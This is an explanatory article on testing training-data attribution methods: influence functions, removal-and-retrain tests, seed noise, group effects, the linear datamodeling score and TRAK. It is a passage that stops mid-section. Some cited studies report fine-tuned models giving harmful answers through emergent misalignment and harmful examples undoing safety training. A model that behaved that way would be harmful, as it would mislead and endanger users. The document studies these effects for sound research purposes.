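# Testing training-data attribution by removing documents and retraining

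## The question and the basic concepts

Training data attribution scores training documents by how much they contributed to a given output of a language model. Researchers use it to trace wrong answers to their origin, to clean training data, and to work out which authors might deserve credit or payment. The result is usually a list of documents ranked by score.

Suppose someone claims that the documents on a list gave a model one of its abilities. The list is right if those documents did contribute, and complete if no other contributing documents are missing. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, call manual inspection a useful sanity check but often a subjective and unreliable one. The direct check is a removal test, which involves deleting the listed documents from the training data, training a new model on the rest, and seeing whether the ability is gone.

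In an invented example, a model correctly answers that the chemist Ilse Varnholt came from the town of Halvenmoor. Five documents in its training data state or entail this fact: an encyclopaedia entry, an obituary, a conference biography, a page of town history that misspells her name, and the answer sheet to a pub quiz. These are called supporting documents, and having several of them is called redundancy. An attribution method returns the encyclopaedia entry, the obituary and the conference biography, along with two documents that don't support the fact, a Halvenmoor bus timetable and a profile of a different chemist.

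Three of the five documents on the list state the fact, so the list's precision is three-fifths. Five documents in the example state the fact and the list contains three of them, so its recall is also three-fifths. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) uses these two measures for attributions in general. Anyone can compute both here because the example specifies which documents state the fact. In a real training corpus, nobody knows how many documents do.

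### Documents, facts and capabilities

In pretraining, a language model starts from random parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across a very large body of text. In fine-tuning, developers continue training the pretrained model on a smaller set of chosen examples. A removal test on fine-tuning data repeats only the fine-tuning, but a removal test on pretraining data repeats all of pretraining, which takes much more computation. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, worked with a corpus of 160 billion tokens in 365 million passages and judged that deleting data and retraining was infeasible at that scale.

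Fine-tuning takes less compute to repeat than pretraining, but the pretrained model may already know the fact. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, avoided this problem by teaching a model facts that no earlier text could contain, such as what an invented function returns, so the fine-tuning documents were the only possible source.

What counts as a "document" varies between studies. Chang and colleagues scored passages of up to 2,048 tokens. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, scored single sentences. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, cut their text into blocks of 256 tokens and started a new block every 128 tokens, so almost every stretch of text is in two blocks. Deleting one of these blocks therefore leaves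 most of its words in the training data, inside the neighbouring blocks.

In most of this research, a fact is a relation between two named things, such as Warsaw and Poland, and a single sentence can state it. A capability is something a model can do across many cases, such as translating, finding bugs in code or planning a laboratory procedure, and usually no single document contains it. Sindlinger and colleagues say that researchers can test a property by removal only if they can identify it by filtering the text and if the property comes from specific training examples rather than from the interaction of many. They admit that this is an idealisation, because a model may assemble a property from pieces, in which case no set of deleted documents fully isolates it.

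Even facts can fail to meet these conditions. Chang and colleagues asked a model for the native language of a man named Carel Steven Adama van Sheltema. The top-scoring passage did not mention his language but said he was born in Amsterdam, which makes Dutch a good guess. Deleting every sentence about his native language would still have left the model able to guess it.

### Influence and its formula

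The influence of a document is how much a model's output would change if the document were added to or removed from the training data. The idea is older than language models. Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, proposed deleting one data point, fitting the regression again, and measuring how far the estimates moved relative to their statistical uncertainty. Doing this for every point would take one regression per point plus one for the full data. Cook showed that the full regression is enough, because the effect of each deletion can be calculated from how poorly that regression fits the point and how much weight the point's position gives it.

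One of Cook's examples used economic data for 1947 to 1962. The data for 1956 fitted worst, but deleting that year hardly changed the estimates. Deleting 1951 changed them most. How badly a data point fits is therefore a poor guide to its influence on the estimates. Similarly, a document that looks relevant may have had little influence on a model.

Neural networks have no such exact shortcut, and retraining by brute force takes a lot of computation even at toy scale. *LoRIF* (2026) measured the effect of deleting each of 50 sequences from a training set of 1,024. This took 2,550 training runs, with everything repeated under 50 random seeds.

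Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought an approximation from robust statistics into modern machine learning. In slightly simplified notation, it reads:

L(q, θ′) − L(q, θ) ≈ (1/n) · ∇L(q, θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(d, θ)

- q is the query, here the question about Varnholt together with its answer, and d is the training document under examination.
- n is the number of training documents.
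- θ stands for the model's parameters after training on all n documents, and θ′ for the parameters after training on all of them except d.
- L is the loss, a number that is high when the model gives a text low probability.
- ∇L is the gradient of the loss: the direction and rate at which the loss changes as the parameters move. The ᵀ lays the gradient on its side, so that the whole product comes out as one number.
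- H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. It records how steeply that loss climbs when the parameters leave their trained values, and H⁻¹ is its inverse.

The left side is what retraining without d would measure, and the right side estimates it using only the existing model. Increasing the weight of document d in training by a tiny amount ε shifts the best parameters by about −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(d, θ). Removing d is the same as changing its weight by −1/n, so it shifts the parameters by about (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇L(d, θ). Multiplying that shift by the gradient of the loss on the query gives the predicted change in that loss.

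A positive number means that the loss on the query would rise without d, so d helped. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) calls helpful documents proponents and harmful ones opponents. Many papers drop the factor 1/n, which does not change the ranking, and some flip the sign because they measure the effect of adding a document rather than removing one.

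Koh and Liang describe H⁻¹ as a measure of the other training points' resistance to the removal of one point. In the Varnholt case, four other documents would keep the parameters roughly where they were if the obituary were deleted, so a faithful estimate of the deletion's effect should be small.

The derivation assumes that training has reached the minimum of the loss and that the loss is strictly convex, shaped like a bowl with a single bottom. Neural networks break both assumptions. In Koh and Liang's tests, predicted and actual changes matched closely for a simple classifier of handwritten digits. For a small neural network of 2,616 parameters, whose training had not converged, the correlation between them was 0.86 over the 100 most influential images.

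Later results are much less encouraging. *dattri* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared nine attribution methods, several of them versions of this formula. All nine beat random scores at predicting the effect of single deletions on a linear classifier, but none did on neural networks.

Randomness in training is probably part of the explanation. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) points out that the classical definition of influence treats training as deterministic, so that one dataset leads to one model. In practice, training starts from random parameters and takes the documents in random order, so two runs on identical data produce different models. This variation, called seed noise, can easily hide the effect of one document. Koh and Liang's neural network test continued from already trained parameters, which probably avoided much of the noise that retraining from scratch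 would add.

The formula also describes only small changes. Koh and Liang left open how to predict the effect of deleting a whole group of data, which is what removing a list of documents does.

### Three claims that a list can make

The word "attribution" covers several different assertions, and a list of documents seldom comes with a note saying which one its maker intends.

The weaker claim is that the documents state the knowledge. Worledge and colleagues call this corroborative attribution. It depends only on the texts. If a different model gave the same answer, the same documents would support it, whether or not that model had trained on them. A reader can check the claim by reading the documents, and a keyword-search formula such as BM25, which doesn't use the model, can often find them.

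A claim about influence means that the documents changed the model. Worledge and colleagues call this contributive attribution and define it by comparison with a model trained without the source. Chang and colleagues found that passages stating a fact are often not the ones that most affect the model's prediction of it. Many high-scoring passages mentioned only one of the two names, or made a common answer more likely in general. The Halvenmoor bus timetable might therefore belong on the list even though it contains nothing about Varnholt, because a page that repeats the town's name may make the model more likely to produce that name.

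The strongest claim is that the identified documents were necessary, meaning that a model trained without them would lack the ability. Yu and colleagues present this as what attribution predicts. A document can change the model without being necessary for the ability.

Retraining without the listed documents tests whether the list as a whole is necessary. Suppose that in the Varnholt case the retrained model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.90 with all five supporting documents in place, 0.89 with any four of them, 0.80 with two, 0.55 with one and 0.02 with none. The last figure is the floor, the score of a model that never had access to the knowledge. Deleting the documents on the method's list leaves the town-history page and the quiz sheet, so the probability falls only to 0.80 and the model still answers "Halvenmoor". The list therefore fails the test of necessity, although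 it includes most of the supporting documents.

That failure does not show that the three documents had no influence. If they had been the only supporting documents in the training data, deleting them would have lowered the probability to its floor. A successful test also would not have shown that every document on the list had influence. Deleting all five supporting documents and the bus timetable would still have lowered the probability to about 0.02, even though the timetable contributed nothing. Because deleting enough documents will remove almost any behavior, any report of a removal test should state the removal budget, which is the number or share of documents deleted.

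How one measures the change also matters. The fall from 0.90 to 0.80 shows up in the loss but not in the answer. Worledge and colleagues draw this distinction with a question about the diameter of the moon. If removing a source changes the model's answer from "3,475 kilometers" to "At least 3,000 kilometers", the source contributed to the content of the answer. If the new answer gives the same distance in metres, the source did not contribute to the content, whatever happened to the loss.

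The same figures show why scores for single documents can mislead about a group. Deleting any one of the five supporting documents lowers the probability by 0.01, which adds up to 0.05, yet deleting all five lowers it by 0.88. Park and colleagues note that the vast majority of attribution methods are additive, meaning that they score a group by summing the scores of its members. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that related training examples can have a total effect much larger than that sum. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) describes the reverse error, in which two near-duplicates each look highly influential, but adding both does little more than adding one. Similarly, adding one supporting document to a corpus that has none raises the probability by 0.53, and adding two raises it by 0.78, well short of twice as much. When documents are redundant, summing their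 individual scores underestimates the effect of deleting them together from the full corpus and overestimates the effect of adding them together to a corpus that has none of them.

Researchers test attribution in several ways. The simplest test deletes the top-ranked documents, retrains the model, and compares the result with a model retrained after deleting the same number of random documents. Another trains many models on random subsets of the data and checks whether the summed attribution scores of the documents in each subset predict how the model trained on it behaves. The linear datamodeling score is based on this idea. Other tests need less compute because they skip the retraining. For example, researchers can give the finished model one extra training step on a single document and measure how the probability of the answer changes. Filtered pretraining needs no ranked list, because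 developers remove a whole class of text, such as material on dangerous biology, train a model from scratch on the rest, and measure what it can still do.

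## Removing the top-ranked documents and retraining

Researchers carry out a removal test in seven steps:

1. Choose the queries, which are prompts that bring out the ability, and split them into one set for ranking documents and another for measuring the result.
2. Score every training document against the ranking queries and sort the documents by score.
3. Set the removal budget, for example 1% of the documents.
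4. Delete documents from the top of the ranking until the budget runs out.
5. Train a new model on the remaining data with the same recipe, meaning the same architecture, optimiser settings and learning rates.
6. Test the new model on the measuring queries.
7. Repeat the deletion and retraining with other budgets and other random seeds.

Measuring the effect of removal on different queries from those used for ranking makes it harder for a ranking to succeed by finding documents that affect only a few particular questions. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ranked fine-tuning examples with 300 questions that a model should decline to answer, such as questions with a false premise, and measured the result on different questions. Pooling the queries into one ranking also saves compute, because each budget and seed needs only one retrained model, instead of the 300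 needed if each question had its own ranking.

Testing only one removal size can be misleading. Removing a few documents may leave enough supporting ones in place that a good list seems to fail, while removing very many makes almost any list seem to work.

### The random-removal control and the floor

Suppose a model correctly answers 80% of multiple-choice questions about chemists. Researchers delete the 10,000 top-ranked documents and retrain, and the new model scores 50%. Deleting any 10,000 documents might lower the score, so they also train a control model after deleting 10,000 random documents, and it scores 78%. They therefore attribute 28 points of the drop, from 78% to 50%, to the ranking's choice of documents, and the other two points to having less data.

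To say what share of the ability has gone, the researchers also need the floor. Each question has five options, and a model trained without any text about chemists scores 20%, which is what guessing would give. No deletion could have taken away more than 78 − 20 = 58 points. So:

share removed = (random-removal score − top-ranked-removal score) / (random-removal score − floor) = (78 − 50) / (78 − 20) ≈ 48%

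The calculated share depends heavily on the floor. If the researchers had assumed a floor of zero, they would have calculated a share of 28/78, or 36%. If a model without the documents could guess 45% of the answers from the chemists' names and nationalities, the true share would be 28/33, or 85%. When the floor is close to the control's score, the denominator is small, so a few points of noise can change the share substantially.

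Rosser and Lee's July 2026 post, *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, uses a test case with a known floor. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations and fine-tuned a model on the mixture. The model developed emergent misalignment, giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects after training on one narrow kind of bad advice. Training on the ordinary conversations alone did not have this effect. Rosser and Lee then ranked all 12,000 examples with several methods, and for each ranking they deleted the top 6,000 and retrained. The last column is calculated from their results using the formula above.

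| Method of choosing 6,000 examples to delete | Risky examples among them | Misaligned answers after retraining | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 0 | 18.72% | – |
| Random choice | 3,019 | 13.94% | 0% |
| EK-FAC, an approximation of the influence formula for large networks | 4,249 | 12.15% | 13% |
| Similarity between changes in the model's internal activations | 4,058 | 6.14% | 56% |
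| Linear classifier trained on the activations | 4,583 | 2.65% | 81% |
| Another language model that reads and scores each example | 5,837 | 0.00% | 100% |
| The known source labels | 6,000 | 0.00% | 100% |

Random deletion removed half of the risky examples but reduced the behaviour by only about a quarter, so the risky examples were redundant. Deleting EK-FAC's list reduced the behaviour by a third, but the resulting rate was only 1.8 percentage points lower than after random deletion. Each rate comes from 800 generated answers, so sampling error alone could produce a gap of that size. EK-FAC's list contained more of the risky examples than the activation method's list, yet deleting it reduced the behaviour much less. Either some risky examples mattered more than others, or the two training runs differed by chance.

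Deleting documents also shortens the training data. If researchers train only on what remains, as Rosser and Lee did, the new model trains on less text and may be slightly worse at everything. If they replace the deleted documents with new text, training keeps its length, but the new text may also teach the ability. Repeating the remaining documents adds no new text, but it gives extra weight to any supporting document that the ranking missed. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, left the deleted example in place and multiplied its loss by zero. Whichever option researchers choose, they have to treat the random-removal control in the same way, so that the side effects affect both models and largely cancel out in the subtraction.

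### Seed noise

*Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) splits the output of a retrained model into two parts:

f(S, ξ) = F(S) + ε(S, ξ)

S is the set of documents left in the training data, and ξ is all the randomness in training. F(S) is the average output over all possible training runs on S, and the seed noise ε(S, ξ) is the deviation of one run's output from that average. A removal test is meant to measure a difference in F, but every measurement includes ε.

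Asking more questions does not solve this problem, because they all go to the same retrained model and their noise is correlated. If one run happens to produce a model that is bad at chemistry, its scores on a thousand chemistry questions will all tend to be low. Only averaging over more training runs reduces this noise, and it does so slowly, because the error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of runs.

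In the Varnholt example, deleting one of the five supporting documents lowers the probability of the right answer by 0.01. If this probability also varies from seed to seed with a standard deviation of 0.05, researchers would need about 200 models trained with the document and 200 trained without it for the effect to be twice its standard error. Deleting three of the documents lowers the probability by 0.10, so two models of each kind would be enough. This is the main reason removal tests delete groups of documents.

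Nguyen and colleagues measured how often the effect of deleting a single training example can be distinguished from noise. They used tiny datasets so that they could test every pair of a training image and a test image. One had 150 training images of three handwritten digits, and the other had 500 from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of labelled photographs. For each deletion, they compared 50 versions of the model trained with the image to 50 trained without it. Each group of 50 consisted of the last five checkpoints from each of ten training runs. They then calculated a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the deletion had no effect. If no deletion had any effect, the p-values should average about 0.5.

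With different starting parameters in each run, the average p-value was 0.33 for the digits and 0.69 for the photographs. When all runs began from the same parameters and only the order of the images varied, the averages fell to 0.025 and 0.49. So the starting parameters caused most of the noise on the digits, and fixing them made most single effects detectable. This worked only for the smallest network, which had two layers. With three layers, the average on the digits rose to 0.37, and with a vision transformer, a larger and more modern design, it rose to 0.79.

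Few pairs of images had a clear effect in nearly all of the experiments, and Nguyen and colleagues recommend trusting attribution scores only for those that did. A single image was between 0.2% and 0.7% of the training data in their datasets. One document is a much smaller share of a pretraining corpus, so its effect is probably even harder to detect unless it is the only source of a fact.

Researchers can also estimate a document's average effect over many retrainings instead of its effect on one model. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) calls this average the expected leave-one-out score. It is well defined even when training is random, but estimating it takes many training runs for every document.

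### Measuring a single passage with paired runs

Another approach is to make two training runs identical except for one piece of text. Speck and Shepard (2026) did this in *Learned, Then Lost* with a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 trained from scratch on about 2.5 billion tokens of web text. At step 200 of 9,536, they replaced one of the 256 rows of text in the batch with a fixed text containing a 194-token passage. Runs with the same seed were identical to the last bit up to that step, and training was deterministic afterwards, so every later difference came from the replaced row.

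The experiment compared four conditions with eight seeds each, for a total of 32 runs. In one condition, the passage was fluent prose about a real person, Jimmie Nicol, whose name appears four times in the training data. In another, it was similar prose about an invented person, Gizmo Harrington. A third used random characters, and the fourth left the original row in place. Each run took 9.8 hours, so studying one position in the data took over 300 hours of training.

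The models learned from a single exposure to a passage. Fifty steps later, models that had seen a passage had a lower loss on it than models that had seen the other one, by 0.039 nats per token for the invented person and 0.044 for the real one. A nat is the unit of loss when it is calculated with natural logarithms, and a difference of 0.04 means the model gives each token about 4% more probability on average. The difference appeared for all eight seeds, but by the end of training it was no longer detectable for either passage.

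For the invented person, this is good evidence that the effect faded. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a final difference of 0.025 nats, and the early effect was well above that. For the real person, the difference it could detect with the same probability was 0.079 nats, so an effect as large as the early one could have lasted to the end of training undetected. The experiment also tested only one pair of passages, inserted very early in the training of one small model. A passage that appears late in training may have a larger effect on the final model.

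Speck and Shepard's results also show why a random-removal control is necessary even when the seeds match. Replacing one row changed the whole run so much that, by the end of training, it was 44% as far from its unchanged twin in parameter space as two runs with different seeds were from each other. This distance was almost the same whether the new row contained fluent prose or random characters. At the final step, the largest difference Speck and Shepard found between changed and unchanged runs was on a passage the changed run had never seen. Anyone who compared the changed run only with its unchanged twin could have mistaken this drift for an effect of the row's content. Speck and Shepard avoided this error by comparing two runs that each had a row replaced. A random-removal control provides the same kind of comparison for deletions.

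### Why the effect of a group differs from the sum

Deleting a group of documents makes the effect large enough to detect, but the scores used to choose those documents estimate the effect of each one separately. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tested how well the sum of such scores predicts the effect of removing a group. They used logistic regression, a simple classifier whose loss has a single minimum, on five datasets that included spam, hospital readmissions and handwritten digits. For each dataset they built 1,700 groups, containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training points. Some groups shared a feature or formed a cluster, some were random, and some consisted of the points with the highest influence on a test example. They retrained without each group and compared the measured effect with the summed influence.

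The sums put the groups in nearly the right order. The rank correlation between predicted and measured effects was between 0.89 and 0.99, where 1 means identical order. But the sums usually underestimated the measured effects, often by a wide margin.

Koh and colleagues trace the underestimate to the Hessian in the influence formula, which is calculated with all the training data in place. The documents in the group contribute to that Hessian, so they are part of what holds the parameters where they are. Once they are gone, the loss is less steep in their direction and the parameters move further than the formula predicts. When the group consists of m identical copies of one point, and the model is a two-class linear classifier, a more accurate estimate of the effect on its prediction is, in simplified notation:

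group effect ≈ m·u / (1 − m·s)

Let u be the influence of one copy, and s the share of the curvature in that point's direction that one copy supplies. Suppose there are five copies and s is 0.19. Deleting one copy has an effect of u/0.81, or about 1.2u, and five such deletions add up to about 6u. Deleting all five copies together has an effect of 5u/0.05, or 100u. Each single deletion has a small effect because the other four copies remain. If s were 0.001, the sum of the single deletions would almost equal the effect of deleting all five together.

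The size of the error therefore depends on how much other data lies in the same direction, which varies by group. Koh and colleagues constructed artificial datasets in which the summed influence ranked groups badly or even had the wrong sign. They could not fully explain why it worked so much better on real datasets, and they left open whether the pattern would hold for neural networks.

In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) studied the same question in neural networks, but got the scores from retraining instead of from a formula. They trained 300,000 image classifiers on CIFAR-10, each on a random half of the 50,000 training images. For each test image, they fitted a linear regression that predicts the model's output from which training images were present. Each training image's weight in this regression is its attribution score. An eight-GPU machine could train 40,000 of these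 models a day, so all 300,000 would take about a week, but retraining large language models this many times is infeasible.

For each of 300 test images, Ilyas and colleagues then looked for the smallest set of training images whose removal would make retrained models misclassify it on average. They removed the 10 images with the highest weights and retrained, then the top 20, the top 40 and so on, and estimated the number at which the average prediction would flip. They added 20% to that number to be safe and retrained several more models to check the result. The prediction flipped for more than 90% of the test images.

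Deleting 250 or fewer training images, at most 0.5% of the data, was enough to flip the predictions for about half of the test images. For a fifth of them, fewer than 40 deletions were enough. When the same search used rankings from other methods, including influence functions and similarity between images, even the best method needed more than 600 deletions to flip a fifth of the test images. A poor ranking can therefore make a prediction look robust when it depends on a few dozen examples. If a removal test fails at a given number of deletions, a small set of responsible documents may still exist.

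Summed scores also predicted the size of the group effects well. Across groups of 10 to 1,280 images that Ilyas and colleagues chose in five ways, the correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.96. In the logistic regression results, by contrast, the sums were too small. The results probably differ because each of Ilyas and colleagues' 300,000 models was missing half of the images. An image's weight therefore reflects its effect when many of its near-duplicates are absent, while the influence formula describes its effect when all of them are present.

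### Null results in language models

Removal tests on language models have often failed to show that influence methods beat random deletion. One possible reason is that the rankings are wrong. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two models with 7 billion parameters on mixtures of harmful and ordinary examples, then checked whether influence methods could find the harmful ones. This mostly tests identification rather than removal, but the harmful examples as a group were clearly responsible for harmful behavior. One of the models, Llama 2, complied with 90% of harmful requests after training on a mixture with 20 harmful examples, and with 0.5% after training on ordinary examples alone.

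When half of the examples were harmful, three influence methods ranked a harmful example first in 92.5% to 95% of cases for Llama 2. When 20 out of 250 were harmful, they did so in 0.1% to 7.3% of cases, below the 8% expected from picking an example at random. A much simpler method, which compares the model's internal representations of the query and the training example, still succeeded in 97.7% of cases.

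Li and colleagues give three reasons for the failure. First, researchers add a constant to the Hessian's diagonal to make it invertible, and in a large model this constant can outweigh the rest of the matrix, leaving almost no information about the other training data in the inverse. Second, the formula requires the loss to be at a minimum, but fine-tuning often stops earlier. Third, they argue that influence functions measure changes in parameters, which do not track changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning on harmful data and on ordinary data moved the parameters by the same distance, but only the harmful data undid the model's safety training. This third argument is weaker than the others because the formula also depends on the gradient of the loss on the query, so two parameter shifts of equal length can have very different predicted effects.

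Rosser and Lee's main experiment suggests a different explanation, that no small set of documents was responsible. They took a version of OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, from before it had been turned into an assistant and fine-tuned it on about 25,000 examples. They studied seven behaviours, such as heavy use of bold type, presenting both sides of an issue, and telling users that their feelings are valid. For each behaviour, they deleted the top 10% or 25% of examples on several rankings and retrained. Except for refusing harmful requests, deleting the top-ranked examples generally did no better than deleting random ones. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples contained "valid" together with words like "feelings" or "concern", yet deleting 10% of the examples did not make the model validate feelings any less.

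Several of the methods had worked on the risky financial advice, so they were not useless in general. That earlier test was a positive control, a case where researchers already know that deleting the right documents removes the behaviour. Without one, a null result could mean that the ranking or the retraining was faulty. The test is weaker evidence for EK-FAC, which barely beat random deletion there too.

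Rosser and Lee's best guess is that the model already had most of these behaviours before fine-tuning, and that almost any fine-tuning data brings them out by making it act as an assistant. Fine-tuning on coding problems alone produced most of them, though not refusal. The starting model gave a usable assistant-style answer only 14.5% of the time, so its low scores may reflect rambling more than a lack of these behaviours. If so, those scores are not a true floor, and most of the apparent gap between them and the fine-tuned model's scores would remain no matter which fine-tuning data was deleted.

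Refusal fits this account, because coding problems alone did not raise it. The behaviour came back when Rosser and Lee supplemented the coding data with the quarter of the examples that ranked highest for refusal. Validating feelings fits less well, because their tests suggest that the model learned it during fine-tuning, yet deletion did not remove it.

Luo and colleagues proposed in September 2026 that the rankings may be useful even when deletion has no measurable effect. They fine-tuned four open models with between 1 and 7 billion parameters. Using EK-FAC, they found the 2.5% of examples that should most strengthen a model's tendency to decline unanswerable questions, and the 2.5% that should most weaken it. They deleted these examples in some runs and doubled their weight in others. In a third set of runs, they kept the instructions but rewrote the responses, either to decline or to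 answer. They used random sets of the same size as controls and kept the order of examples the same in every run.

Deleting or upweighting the examples had weak and unstable effects, sometimes in the wrong direction, and using other weights did not help. Rewriting the responses consistently shifted the behaviour in the intended direction, and by more than rewriting random examples.

Luo and colleagues found the same contrast when they repeated the experiment with refusal of harmful requests on one of the models. On all five benchmarks, deleting the examples predicted to support refusal left the model safer than deleting random examples. On HarmBench, one of the five, where higher scores mean safer, the model scored 0.841 before any change, 0.825 after the targeted deletion, and 0.806 after the random one. The score fell to 0.416 when the researchers instead rewrote the targeted responses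 so that they complied.

The rewriting results don't show that the listed documents caused the behaviour, because they don't show what the model would have done without those documents. A rewritten example teaches the model something new, so the test measures how much the model learns from new text in that position. Rewriting random examples in the same way lowered the HarmBench score to 0.631, about half the drop from targeted rewriting. The larger drop from targeting suggests that EK-FAC finds good places to intervene, which is useful for changing a model.

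## The linear datamodeling score

A removal test evaluates only the top of a ranking. Park and colleagues proposed the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which uses all of the attribution scores. It measures how well those scores predict the behaviour of models trained on random subsets of the data.

### How the score works

For a query q and a training set of n documents, researchers calculate the LDS in four steps:

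1. Draw m random subsets of the training set, S₁ to Sₘ, each containing the same share α of the documents.
2. Train one or more models on each subset and measure their output on the query, such as the log-odds of the right answer or the loss with its sign flipped. With several models per subset, take the average. Call the result f(q, Sⱼ).
3. Predict the output for each subset by adding up the attribution scores of the documents in it: g(Sⱼ) = Σ τᵢ, where τᵢ is the score of document i for this query and the sum runs over the documents in Sⱼ.
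4. Calculate the Spearman correlation ρ between the m measured outputs and the m predictions.

LDS = ρ( [f(q, S₁), …, f(q, Sₘ)], [g(S₁), …, g(Sₘ)] )

Spearman correlation compares only rankings. A value of 1 means the same order, about 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order. A method's overall LDS is its average score over many queries.

Suppose there are four training documents, and a method gives them scores of 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0. Researchers train models on four subsets of two documents each:

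| Documents in the subset | Predicted output | Measured output | Predicted rank | Measured rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.9 | 0.80 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.7 | 0.85 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 4 | 4 |

The method has the first two subsets the wrong way round. The squared differences between the ranks are 1, 1, 0 and 0, which add up to 2, so:

ρ = 1 − 6 · 2 / (4 · (4² − 1)) = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8

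Real tests use many more subsets. Park and colleagues drew 100, each containing half of the training data, and trained 500 models, five on each subset. They calculated the correlation for each of 2,000 test examples and averaged the results. In their experience, 100 to 500 models are enough, because the average over many test examples stabilizes quickly.

The LDS depends only on the order of the predictions, so it does not measure whether they have the right size. Multiplying all four scores by ten would leave the LDS at 0.8. Subtracting 0.2 from each score would also leave it unchanged, since every subset has two documents and every prediction would fall by 0.4. But documents 3 and 4 would then have negative scores, which would mark them as harmful. A high LDS is therefore evidence that some documents help more than others, but not evidence about which ones are harmful.

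Seed noise limits how high the score can go. Suppose the noise in a single training run has the same variance as the true effect of changing the training subset. Even a method that predicted the true effects perfectly would then have a correlation of only about 0.71 with the outputs of single runs, or about 0.91 with the average of five runs per subset.

### Why researchers use it

Park and colleagues mainly argue that a method for measuring the importance of training examples should be able to predict what happens when the training data changes. The LDS tests this directly. They considered two other quantitative tests. One compares the scores with the measured effect of deleting each document, but measuring that effect usually takes too much computation for large models. The other checks whether the scores help with a practical task, such as finding mislabelled data, but the result depends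 on the details of that task. The LDS gives a single number and works for both images and text.

The same 500 models can also evaluate any number of attribution methods on any number of queries, whereas a removal test needs new models for every list. To compute the score, researchers don't need to know which documents state a fact, as they do for precision and recall. Seed noise is also less of a problem than with single deletions, because two random halves of a training set differ by many documents.

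### Additivity and datamodels

Adding up scores in step 3 assumes that the documents in a group contribute independently. In *STRIDE*, Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026) make this a formal assumption, stating that the effect of removing any set of documents is approximately the sum of one fixed number per document. Park and colleagues point out that the influence formula makes the same assumption implicitly, because it is a first-order approximation that treats the output as a linear function of the document weights.

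Redundant documents violate this assumption, as the Varnholt example showed. The LDS is less strict than the assumption, however, because it only requires the sums to be in the right order. Summed influence scores that are all far too small can still produce a high LDS.

The most direct way to get a high LDS is to choose the scores that best predict the outputs of retrained models. This is what Ilyas and colleagues did with the regressions they fitted to their image classifiers, which they call datamodels. For a query q, they choose the weights w₁ to wₙ that minimise:

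(1/m) Σⱼ ( f(q, Sⱼ) − Σ wᵢ )² + λ Σ |wᵢ|

The inner sum in the first term runs over the documents in Sⱼ, so this term measures how far the summed weights are from the measured outputs. The second term is a penalty that pushes most weights to exactly zero, on the assumption that each prediction depends on only a few training examples. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. Ilyas and colleagues choose it separately for each query, using models left out of the regression.

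These regressions' predictions for new random subsets had a correlation above 0.99 with the measured outputs. But the method requires training many models. Besides the 300,000 image classifiers trained on half of the data, Ilyas and colleagues trained 1.5 million on random tenths of it, 750,000 on fifths and 600,000 on three-quarters. Park and colleagues describe datamodels as an "oracle" for the LDS, with excellent scores but often too much computation to be practical.

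### How TRAK approximates a datamodel

Park and colleagues designed TRAK to come close to datamodels with far fewer trained models. It replaces the neural network with a logistic regression, for which statisticians already have a good formula for the effect of deleting one example. It has five steps:

1. Linearise the model. Near its trained parameters θ*, the network's output is approximately f(q; θ*) + ∇f(q; θ*)ᵀ(θ − θ*), a linear function of the parameters θ. The output f is log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the right answer. With this choice, training the linearised model is a logistic regression in which the features of each example are its gradient.
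2. Project the gradients. A gradient has one entry per parameter, possibly billions. Multiplying it by a random matrix shortens it to k entries, and a theorem by Johnson and Lindenstrauss guarantees that the inner products between gradients stay almost the same with high probability.
3. Solve the logistic regression for the effect of each training example, using a simplified version of the statisticians' formula.
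4. Average over several models, each trained on a different random subset of the data.
5. Move every score towards zero by a fixed amount, and set scores smaller than that amount to exactly zero.

For one model, the third step gives training example i the score:

τᵢ = φ(q)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φᵢ · (1 − pᵢ)

Here φ(q) and φᵢ are the projected gradients for the query and for training example i, and Φ is a matrix that stacks the projected gradients of all training examples. The matrix ΦᵀΦ takes the place of the Hessian in the influence formula. The last factor is the probability the model gives to wrong answers on example i, so examples the model already fits well get small scores.

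Averaging over models reduces the effect of seed noise. Training each model on a random subset also helps with duplicates, as it does for datamodels. In the fifth step, Park and colleagues choose the threshold that gives the highest LDS on a set of trained models, so they partly tune TRAK to the score they then use to evaluate it.

TRAK matched the LDS of datamodels on an image task and on a language task, in which a BERT model judges whether a sentence answers a question. It needed 100 to 1,000 times less computation.

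### Scores on language models

Results for generative language models vary widely, and much of the variation comes from how researchers set up the test. The highest scores come from *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025), which aims to calculate the influence function exactly rather than approximate it. The method gives each training document a weight, 1 if the document is present and 0 if it is absent, then works backwards through every step of training to find how a small change in each weight would change the final output.

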